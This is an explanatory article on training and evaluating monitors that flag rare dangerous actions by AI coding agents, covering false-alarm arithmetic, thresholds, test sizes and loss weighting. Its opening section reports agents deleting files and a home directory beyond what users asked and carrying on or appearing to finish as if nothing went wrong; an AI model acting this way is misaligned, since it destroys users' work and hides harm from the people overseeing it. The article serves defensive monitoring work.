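# Training monitors to catch rare failures on tasks an AI model usually gets right

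## Why rare failures are hard to learn and hard to catch

In AI safety, a monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags possible failures, meaning dangerous errors by the system. The monitor can be a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories), a language model instructed to look for danger, or a person. A flag may stop an action, send it to a human reviewer or pass it to a slower and more expensive monitor. Most monitors learn from examples that people have already labeled as failures or harmless cases. A system that is nearly always right produces very few failures to learn from, and those few may look much like its ordinary work.

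Coding agents illustrate the problem. In these programs, a language model does software work on its own, reading files, editing them and running commands on the user's machine, sometimes hundreds in one session. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions deletes something it should have kept, and the rest are fine. The user's request may be harmless. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, gives the example of a request to "prepare the directory for a clean run". The agent should remove only temporary files, but a careless one also removes the input data. A filter for dangerous requests would not catch this, so developers have to monitor the agent's actions, as Anthropic does with its coding agent Claude Code.

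*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including deletions like these. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent tried to remove a file named "~", which the command line expands to the user's home directory, and erased the home directory. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of overreach, agents sometimes skipped checking file dependencies, removed the wrong file, and still appeared to finish the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that agents operating a whole computer treated source files and backups as clutter when a harmless instruction set no limits on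 a clean-up.

Collections of accidents cannot show the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are failures. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight agents eight times on each of 480 office tasks from banking, consulting and law. No task called for deleting a file, but 36 of the 30,720 runs (0.12%) included a deletion. A run could last up to 250 steps, so the rate per action was lower. The tasks were all office work, and some of the deletions may have been harmless, but one bad action in 10,000 is a plausible working figure.

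### Scarcity, imbalance and resemblance

A log of a million actions by this agent contains about 100 wrong deletions. The monitor has to learn about unescaped characters, misread folder names, over-broad clean-ups and every other kind of error from those 100 examples, and some kinds will appear once or not at all. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, distinguish this shortage of examples from the imbalance between failures and successes. A log of a hundred million actions with 10,000 failures would be just as imbalanced, but the shortage would be mostly gone. Giving the existing 100 more weight in training adds no new kinds of failure, so someone has to find or create more examples.

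The rarity of failures also causes problems during training, which adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. Monitors are usually trained with log loss. The monitor gives each action a probability p of being a failure. The loss is −ln p if the action is a failure and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. The loss is therefore close to zero for a confident correct answer, but 4.6 for a real failure that the monitor gave a probability of 1%.

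Suppose that halfway through training the monitor assigns a 1% probability of failure to every harmless action and 50% to every failure. Each harmless action adds about 0.01 to the loss, so the 999,900 harmless actions add about 10,000 in total, while the hundred failures add 69. Raising all the failures from 50% to 99% would be a huge improvement in practice, but it would reduce the total loss by only 68, whereas lowering the harmless actions from 1% to 0.9%, which hardly matters in practice, would reduce it by about 1,000. If training uses random batches of 256 actions, only about one batch in 39 contains a failure. One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on failures so that they count for more, though its effect on neural networks is less straightforward than it looks.

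Adding more examples or giving them more weight won't help much if the monitor's input lacks the information that distinguishes a failure. A command that deletes a folder called "build" is routine in one project but a disaster in another where somebody keeps the only copy of their results there. Because the command is the same in both projects, the monitor needs information about the folder's contents and the user's intentions to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the filters that many agent products apply to command text. A single command can have many effects, and there are many ways to delete the same file.

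Failures that resemble ordinary work are also hard to label correctly. In 10% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish what the user knew, the user noticed the harm only later. Until then, a log of the session would have counted as clean. Wrongly labeling harmless actions as failures matters even more when failures are scarce. If reviewers make this mistake on one harmless action in 10,000, they add about 100 false examples to the 100 real ones, so about half of the monitor's training examples of failure are ordinary work.

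### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose training goes well and the monitor catches 90% of failures, with a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it flags) of 1%. These figures would be respectable in many applications. Over a million actions, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are real failures, would be 0.9%, so reviewers would read about 112 alarms for each real failure they found.

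| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Failures caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A monitor's precision depends almost entirely on how rarely it flags harmless actions, and catching more failures barely raises it. Even a monitor that caught all 100 failures would have a precision of only 1% if its false-alarm rate were 1%.

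Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic statement of this argument for security. It concerns software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 were related to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered the share of real alarms only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of alarms were false even with perfect detection. Several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high by this standard, although a few came close to meeting it.

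His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and so was his estimate of how much the staff would tolerate. He knew of no experiments on security officers, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its signals are false. There is now some similar evidence from coding agents. Many of them ask the user's permission before acting, and Zhong and colleagues describe how frequent requests wear users down until they approve everything blindly or turn the requests off.

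The harm from a false alarm, however, depends on what happens after an action is flagged. The roughly 10,000 actions flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate contain 90 failures, so the base rate among them is nearly 1%, up from 0.01%. A more careful monitor that would be too expensive to run on all million actions can check these 10,000. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The second monitor can't catch failures that the first one missed, because it never sees them.

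### Where to set the threshold

A monitor that outputs probabilities still needs a threshold, the value above which it flags an action. The right value follows from two costs. Flagging an action wastes effort if the action is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass does damage if it is a failure, so the expected cost of that is p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

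p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Elkan (2001) derived this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that, under it, acting as if something is true can be right even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

For the coding agent, if a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm and a wrong deletion wastes two working days (960 minutes), the threshold is 5/965, or about 0.5%. Even the monitor with 0.9% precision then saves more time than it uses. Reviewing its false alarms takes about 830 hours, and the 90 deletions it stops would have wasted 1,440. This seems to conflict with Axelsson's conclusion. But the calculation assumes that a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row will still spend five minutes on the next one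 and recognise the real failure when it comes, which Axelsson doubted.

The rule also requires that p be a true probability. It won't be if developers train a monitor on a mixture of half failures and half harmless actions, then deploy it where failures are 1 in 10,000. Elkan proved a formula that corrects for this, assuming the proportions have changed but failures and harmless actions each look the same as before. The formula multiplies the monitor's odds by the odds of a failure in deployment and divides by the odds of a failure in the training data. For example, a score of 99% from the half-and-half monitor means odds of 99 to 1. The correction reduces these to about 1 to 100, so about 1% of alarms with that score are real failures.

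Ling and Sheng note that doubling the frequency of the rare class has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing it. One could therefore change the proportion of rare cases in the training data instead of moving the decision threshold. Elkan advised against this for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the standard methods of his day, because changing the proportion had little effect on what they learned. He recommended training on the original data and then adjusting the threshold.

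### Why accuracy and AUROC mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is close to worthless at these base rates. A monitor that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of the agent's actions, while the monitor that catches 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate is right about only 99.0%. The mistake is choosing accuracy as the goal. Ling and Sheng note that if accuracy really is the goal, and the test data have the same proportions as the training data, calling everything harmless is often the correct solution.

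Researchers who know this often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, it is convenient for comparing results across datasets, but two very different monitors can have the same AUROC.

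AUROC averages a monitor's catch rate over all possible false-alarm rates, but a busy reviewer could handle only the very lowest ones. For example, one monitor might rank 98% of failures above every harmless action and be unable to tell the other 2% from ordinary work. A second might rank every failure above 99% of harmless actions but below the other 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms per million actions, the first catches 98% of failures and the second catches none. The second must raise about 10,000 false alarms per million actions before it catches its first failure.

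A more useful figure is the miss rate, the share of failures the monitor lets through, at a fixed false-alarm rate. The developer works out how many alarms the reviewers can handle, sets the threshold to produce that many, and counts the misses. Axelsson similarly recommended judging false alarms against the number of real intrusions expected. Comparing two monitors at different false-alarm rates doesn't show which is better, because either could catch more failures by flagging more.

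### How many failures a test needs

Measuring how often a monitor misses failures requires examples of failures, so the shortage that makes training hard also makes testing hard. Suppose a monitor catches all n failures in its test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for m gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest miss rate that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same formula to plan small trials, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

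*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this short form, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and advises using it for n above 30. If a monitor catches all of 30 failures, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures with no misses. The example agent would produce 300 failures in three million actions, and someone would have to find them without relying on the monitor being tested. Harmless actions are plentiful, so the 30,000 needed to bound the false-alarm rate at 0.01% are easy to collect.

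The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in deployment. Three hundred variations on one invented accident count as far fewer than 300 independent cases. The same caution applies to counts of the agent's own failures. Three of the eight agents that Vidgen and colleagues tested deleted nothing in 3,840 runs each, which bounds each agent's deletion rate at about 0.08% if the runs were independent. But those runs were eight attempts at each of 480 tasks. If repeated attempts at a task tend to go the same way, the effective number of runs is closer to 480 and the bound is closer to 0.6%, about the rate of GPT-5.2, the agent with the most deletions.

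### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

A model that produces no failures in a test of 1,000 requests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a request that produced no failure in the test may still produce one in every 200 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from a test of the same size by estimating each request's probability of producing a failure, either by sampling many answers or by using the model's output probabilities directly.

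The forecast depends on the requests with the highest probabilities. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the extremes. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions, once scores are high enough, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. With 1,000 test requests, those ten scores cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line estimates the score at the top 0.001%, roughly the worst request in 100,000.

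The main tests of this forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst request came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and the requests in both came from the same source.

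Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out when such forecasts err and in which direction. Fitting a line to a handful of top scores biases the forecast, whatever the model. For nearly any number of scores and any deployment size that a developer would choose, this bias makes the forecast too high on average, which is safer than too low. Very high scores that thin out faster than the straight line implies add to this bias, while scores that thin out more slowly offset it.

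The dangerous case is a rare kind of input that has a high failure rate and happens to be missing from the test set. In one experiment, a program steered through small grid worlds, and about 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps. On average, a test set contained 0.15 of these layouts and a deployment about three, so most test sets had none and nearly every deployment had at least one. In another experiment, a language model guarded a password against ordinary tricks and a few prompts that the researchers had optimised to extract it. In an illustrative run, the model's chance of leaking the password on the worst prompt was about 93%, but the estimate from the line was about 35%.

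Schwarzer and Niekum reduced such errors by training the monitored model further, with the forecast error as the loss. On a small language model, this cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about sixtyfold. But they had planted the rare inputs themselves, and their training data contained examples of them. A developer testing a coding agent may not know to look for a file named "~". If none of the test requests involves a name like that, the ten highest scores come from other kinds of mistake, and the line through them gives no information about the risk of erasing the home directory.

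## Importance weighting in neural networks

With importance weighting, training minimises

(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output on example i, yᵢ is the correct label, ℓ is the loss and wᵢ is the example's weight. The developer of a monitor would usually give every harmless action a weight of 1 and every failure the same larger weight, w.

Statisticians developed importance weighting to estimate an average over one population from a sample of another. If the sample comes from a distribution p and the target population has distribution q, multiplying each observation by q(x)/p(x) makes the estimate correct on average, as Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. For example, a developer may want a monitor's average loss on an equal mix of failures and harmless actions, but have only a log of a million actions with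 100 failures. Each failure then gets a weight of 5,000 and each harmless action a weight of about 0.5. Half of the total weight rests on 100 examples, so a few unusual ones can distort the result. Kimura and Hino describe this instability in small samples and a common remedy, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 and accepting some bias. With a power of one half, a failure counts 100 times as much as a harmless action instead of 10,000 times.

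### Why a weight acts like a lower threshold

Consider all the actions that look a certain way to the monitor, and let p be the true share of failures among them. If the monitor gives them a probability q, their average weighted log loss is −wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is lowest when

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p),

so the weight multiplies the predicted odds by w. A logistic regression can make this change exactly. Its log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the input features, and adding ln w to the constant is enough. If the model is well specified (some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities) and has plenty of data, weighting changes nothing else.

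In the earlier cost example, a missed deletion cost 192 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold was about 0.5%. The developer could instead train with w = 192 and flag everything above 50%. An action with a true failure probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. The weight multiplies these odds by 192, which gives 1.94 to 1, or a probability of 66%, so the monitor flags the action. An action with a true probability of 0.2% gets 28%, so the monitor doesn't flag it. The unweighted monitor with the 0.5% threshold makes the same decisions. Both monitors also rank actions in the same order, so they have the same miss rate at every false-alarm rate.

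Importance weights have a larger effect when the model is too simple for the data. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line can't fit the whole curve, and the weights influence where its errors fall. But a large neural network can usually fit its whole training set, so it doesn't have to trade errors on one example against those on another.

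### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

In a paper first posted as a preprint in 2018, Byrd and Lipton tested how importance weights affect such networks. In the main experiment, they trained a small image-recognition network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained with each for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated each run from nine random starting points.

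Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most weightings the final share of dog labels was indistinguishable from that of an unweighted network. Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed on individual images. When a majority vote over nine runs decided each weighting's label for a test image, an average of 82% of the weightings gave the same label. The average was 78% among runs that differed only in their starting point.

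The same thing happened with BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, but it took much longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights.

The cat and dog data were balanced, so the weights had no imbalance to correct. Byrd and Lipton therefore also removed part of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the networks still favoured the more common class. In another test, they mislabelled 5% of the training images so that the two classes overlapped. The network could still fit every label, and the weights still had little effect.

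Some common training methods preserved part of the weighting:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers. A deeper network that used it still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and stopped responding when Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not explain why.
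- Early stopping worked because it ended training before the effect had faded.

The effect of a weight of 100 depends on the size of the L2 penalty or the number of epochs, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to set either one to produce a desired weighting.

### Why the effect fades

Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to an example's correct label, so that m is positive when the network is right. The log loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large.

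1. When the network has classified every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss on all of them at once by scaling up its scores. There is no best finite scale, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, keeps increasing it.
2. A weight w changes the loss on an example from e⁻ᵐ to we⁻ᵐ, which equals e^−(m − ln w). It is the same as subtracting a fixed amount, ln w, from the example's score. For a weight of 256 the amount is only 5.5.
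3. As the scores grow without limit, a fixed amount matters less and less.
4. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which are those closest to the boundary between the classes. The boundary settles where it is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. This is the maximum-margin boundary.

A case with one feature and two training examples shows the size of the effect. The examples are a failure with a weight of 256 and a harmless action two units away. If the score changes by 5 per unit of distance, the two examples balance with the boundary about 1.6 units from the failure and 0.4 from the harmless action, so the weight greatly enlarges the region that the monitor flags. If the score changes by 50 per unit, the distances are 1.06 and 0.94, and the boundary is almost in the middle.

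*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument. Weighting an example by 256 is equivalent to including 256 copies of it. The copies are all at the same point, so they don't move the widest gap between the classes.

Byrd and Lipton had relied on a proof about unweighted linear models. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to weighted losses. For a linear model that can separate its training data, they showed that the distance from the maximum-margin solution after t steps is at most proportional to 1/ln t, whatever the weights. If the distance actually shrinks at that rate, halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, so weights can matter for a long time in practice. Training approaches that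 solution faster if the heaviest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary, which is related to the idea behind focal loss. For networks with several layers, Xu and colleagues proved that, as an L2-style penalty shrinks to zero, the margin approaches the same maximum under any bounded weights. The proof doesn't cover networks with some ordinary components, such as constant terms in each layer.

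Xu and colleagues give an upper limit on the error rate in the population where the model will be used. One part of the limit counts training examples that lie too close to the decision boundary. The other part grows with the difference between that population and the training data, and shrinks with a wider margin and more examples. Once a network has separated its training data, the first part can be zero, and the importance weights affect the limit only through the margin reached when training stops. Good weights can therefore help a network that trains for a limited time by widening the margin sooner, whereas the developer of a monitor wanted them to move the boundary away from the failures. Strong regularisation keeps the weights effective, but it also changes the margin, so Xu and colleagues warn that it may not improve generalisation.

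*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128:1. The effect of weighting was gone by about epoch 230. As before, L2 regularisation restored some of it but dropout did not. But when the training images were imbalanced, by up to 16:1, weighting didn't help even with L2 regularisation. Vo ran only three copies of each network and suspected that differences in the amount of training data had affected this result. In a toy problem with two features and a 10:1 imbalance, weighting still helped a small network after 10,000 epochs, even though the network could separate the classes.

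### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues attributed the fading effect to the exponential tail of the log loss. They replaced it with a polynomial tail, so that the loss on a confidently correct example falls like 1/mᵅ. Doubling every score then divides every such loss by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative influence. In the two-example case with α = 1, a weight of 256 on the failure keeps the boundary 16 times as far from it as from the harmless action, however large the scores become.

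Another approach trains the model to separate rare classes by a wider margin. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derived the size of that margin from the class frequencies. Their simpler method is applied after training and subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit, the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability. If 1 in 10,000 examples is a failure, this raises the failure score by ln 9,999, or about 9.2, relative to the harmless score. For a monitor with only two classes, this is just another way to change the threshold.

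Their second method builds the correction into training. The loss on a failure becomes ln(1 + 9,999e⁻ᵐ), with the class ratio inside the logarithm, whereas ordinary weighting puts it outside. When the monitor gets a failure badly wrong, training pushes the score m up no harder than it would without the correction, but it keeps pushing until m is well above 9.2. An earlier method, LDAM, sets margins proportional to the class frequency raised to the power −1/4, so failures at 1 in 10,000 would get a margin ten times that of harmless actions.

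Menon and colleagues tested these methods on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common of the ten classes had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They measured the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class. It was 27.2% with ordinary training, 26.7% with LDAM, 22.6% with the correction applied after training and 22.3% with the correction in the loss. Tuning the strength of the correction applied after training reduced its error to 19.1%.

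The correction inside the loss can also fade. For large m, ln(1 + 9,999e⁻ᵐ) is almost the same as 9,999e⁻ᵐ, the ordinary weighted loss. Wang and colleagues point out that such additive corrections therefore lose their effect without regularisation or early stopping. Corrections that multiply the logits change the final boundary, and the vector-scaling loss combines both kinds. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on classifying cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. Except in the early-stopping run, they trained every network until it fitted all its training examples. The test set was balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

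| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log loss, no weights | 60.5% |
| Log loss, weighted | 57.8% |
| Log loss, weighted, stopped early | 62.5% |
| Log loss, surplus cats discarded | 58.5% |
| LDAM | 58.7% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 66.9% |
| Polynomial tail, weights cubed | 67.3% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 69.3% |

The last three methods clearly beat weighted log loss, but they needed tuning. The vector-scaling loss scored only 58.6% with settings from its inventors' published range. Tuning requires labeled failures held out of training, and a monitor's developer has few to spare.

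Balanced error and balanced accuracy also suit monitors poorly, because they give equal weight to the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Over a million of the coding agent's actions, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate adds about 10,000 false alarms, while a one-point rise in the miss rate adds one missed failure.

### Resampling instead of weighting

A developer can also resample the data by repeating failures or discarding harmless actions. Ling and Sheng's point that repeating failures is equivalent to weighting them holds exactly if training uses the whole dataset at every step. In practice each step uses a small random batch, and An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that the two methods then behave differently. The average update is the same, but weighting makes the updates far more erratic,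 because most batches from the agent's log contain no failures and an occasional batch contains one with an enormous weight. Resampling gives every batch a similar number of failures at ordinary weight.

An and colleagues worked out the consequences for a toy model with one parameter and two possible solutions, one slightly better than the other. Training stays near the better solution only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is small enough. When the two groups should count about equally, the limit on the learning rate under weighting is 4 divided by (1 + the ratio of common to rare examples). At the agent's ratio of 9,999 to 1, that is 0.0004. Under resampling, the limit is about 2 at any ratio. Above its limit, weighted training can drift away from the better solution even if it starts there.

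Repeating rare examples makes updates steadier, but it also increases the risk of overfitting, meaning that the model learns the particular examples instead of what they have in common. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this risk in *Upsample or Upweight?*, which studied language models trained on a few common languages and many rare ones. Repeating the rare data also made training converge faster. They recommended repeating it heavily at first and then less. A monitor trained thousands of times on the same 100 wrong deletions could overfit in the same way. Repetition also doesn't change the maximum-margin boundary, for the reason Wang and colleagues gave.

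Discarding harmless examples can move that boundary, because some of them may have determined where it was. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class did change their networks' predictions, and suggested it as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large. Wang and colleagues found that discarding data didn't help with cats and dogs. But in a task on hair colour in photographs of faces, where the rarest group had only 33 training examples, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 43% to 72%, with a standard error of almost nine points. The drawback for a monitor is that matching 100 failures with 100 harmless actions means discarding 999,800 other harmless actions, including most of the unusual but legitimate deletions that cause false alarms.

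### When weighting should still matter for a monitor

Developers most commonly fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs, stopping long before the point at which BERT's predictions settled. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) describes a typical recipe. The largest class in the training data had 225 times as many examples as the smallest, and training lasted at most one to three epochs. Each class was weighted by (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), where n is the number of examples in the class and β is 0.9995. This formula avoids extreme weights. For the agent's log, it would make each failure count about 20 times as much as a harmless action, instead of 9,999 times.

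*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted fine-tuning. The weighted loss gave more weight to medically critical cases, and the mildest weighting ranged from 0.75 for non-critical cases to 1.25 for critical ones. For every language model tested, at least one of three weightings beat the unweighted loss. However, picking the best of three favours weighting, and the models were writing medical text, which is quite different from detecting rare failures.

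Weights can also have a lasting effect on a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, because a probe often has too few parameters to separate its training data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed the similar case of a network in which only the last layer is retrained. They assumed that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, used a squared-error loss, and looked for the weight on failures that minimises the larger of the two classes' error rates. The best weight is higher than the ratio of harmless examples to failures, and it rises with the number of input dimensions. With 100 failures in a million actions and 100 dimensions, it is about 20,000, twice the class ratio. Once there are twice as many dimensions as failures, here 200, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal.

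The activations of a large language model have thousands of dimensions, but many may carry little information. In two image tasks, Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three dimensions captured 99% of the variation, and they used this smaller count in their formula. With only 20 training examples, the higher weight gave much better results on the worse class than a weight equal to the class ratio. In their theory, weighting also did better than discarding the surplus examples, and its advantage grew with the imbalance. But equal error rates are the wrong target for the agent's monitor, because a false alarm rate of even 1% is too high. The developer would have to raise the threshold again afterwards, which would leave only the weight's effect on how the probe ranks actions.

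Weights also keep their effect when the classes overlap so that no model can separate them. Xu and colleagues proved for linear models that the weights permanently determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate. The wrong labels in Byrd and Lipton's experiment did not create this kind of overlap, because every image was different and the network could memorise each one. A monitor that reads only command text does face it, because the same command, such as one that deletes a "build" folder, can be right in one case and wrong in another. If one such deletion in 1,000 is wrong, a weight of 192 on failures gives every deletion a failure probability of 16%, and a weight of 2,000 gives every deletion 67%. At a threshold of 50%, the first monitor misses all of these failures, and the second catches them all but raises 999 false alarms for each one.

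## Focal loss in object detection

A class weight makes every failure count more, whether it is easy or hard for the monitor to detect. Focal loss instead weights examples by difficulty. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for programs that find and name objects in photographs.

A one-stage detector checks about 100,000 overlapping boxes in each photograph and decides what, if anything, each one contains. Only a few boxes contain an object, and most of the rest are obvious background, such as empty sky. Two-stage detectors avoid most of this imbalance. Their first network cuts the candidates to one or two thousand, and their second usually trains on batches with a fixed ratio, such as three background boxes for each object. One-stage detectors could potentially be simpler and faster, but they were less accurate. Lin and colleagues traced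 the lower accuracy to the easy background boxes, whose tiny losses added up to more than the losses on the objects.

### The formula

The focal loss on one example is

−α (1 − pₜ)^γ ln pₜ.

- pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is close to 1 for an easy example.
- −ln pₜ is the ordinary log loss.
- (1 − pₜ)^γ shrinks the loss on easy examples. The developer chooses γ, and setting it to 0 gives log loss again.
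- α is a class weight. Examples of the rare class get α, and examples of the common class get 1 − α in its place.

Suppose a monitor gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 10,000 harmless cases, but gives the one failure in the batch a probability of only 0.1. Leaving out the class weight, the losses are:

| | Log loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless cases, total | 100.5 | 0.01 |
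| One failure | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| Failure's share of the total | 2.2% | 99.5% |

Focal loss hardly changes the loss on the failure, but it reduces the loss on each harmless case by a factor of 10,000. It has a similar effect on the gradients, which training follows. The failure's share of the total gradient with respect to the model's scores rises from 0.9% to 97%.

Focal loss applies the factor (1 − pₜ)^γ to both classes in the same way. If the batch also contained ten harmless actions that the monitor mistook for failures with 90% confidence, each would have the same loss as the real failure, whose share of the total would drop to 9%. Lin and colleagues found that, in a trained detector, raising γ barely changed how the loss was spread over the objects but concentrated nearly all the background loss on a small fraction of difficult boxes. Focal loss therefore works largely by selecting hard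 negatives, which in a monitor are the harmless actions that cause false alarms.

### Lin and colleagues' experiments

The experiments used COCO, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and a one-stage detector called RetinaNet. The measure was average precision (AP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and runs from 0 to 100. Unlike AUROC, AP falls when false alarms outnumber real detections.

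Training with plain log loss failed at the start. A new network gives every box a probability of about 50%, so 100,000 background boxes produce a loss of about 69,000 for a single kind of object. Lin and colleagues set the constant in the last layer to −ln((1 − π)/π) with π = 0.01, so that every box started at about 1%. This reduced the initial loss to about 1,000, and training then worked. For a monitor of the coding agent, which fails on 1 in 10,000 actions, the matching constant would be about −9.2.

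| Loss | α | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no initial bias | none | training failed |
| Log loss | equal weights | 30.2 |
| Log loss | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Log loss | 0.99 | 28.7 |
| Log loss | 0.999 | 25.1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 32.9 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| Focal loss, γ = 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

Background boxes outnumbered objects by roughly 1,000 to 1, but weighting objects by about that ratio (α = 0.999) worked worse than using no class weights. With γ = 2, the best α gave each object a third of the weight of a background box. Focusing had already removed most of the easy background's contribution to the loss, so objects needed less weight.

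Lin and colleagues also compared focal loss with online hard-example mining, which trains only on the boxes with the highest losses. On a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0 AP, while the best version of hard-example mining reached 32.8. After longer training on larger images, RetinaNet scored 39.1 on the official test, compared with 36.8 for the best two-stage detector and 33.2 for the best earlier one-stage detector. The exact formula mattered little, since another loss that also shrank on easy examples did almost as well.

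Later work questioned whether focusing was the reason for the gain. *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports training RetinaNet with plain log loss, but with the initial predicted probability of an object set to 1 in 100,000 for every box and the classification loss multiplied by 0.1. This version reached 36.3 AP, against 36.4 with focal loss. A detector learns to position its boxes at the same time as it learns to classify them. Chen and colleagues concluded that the imbalance had distorted the size of the classification updates, which focal loss happened to correct. Their method for automatically keeping the classification and positioning losses in proportion reached 37.0 AP.

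A monitor that only classifies has no second loss to balance, so this remedy doesn't apply directly. But a developer should compare focal loss with log loss trained using a suitable starting bias and learning rate, because a badly tuned baseline can make focal loss look much better than it is.

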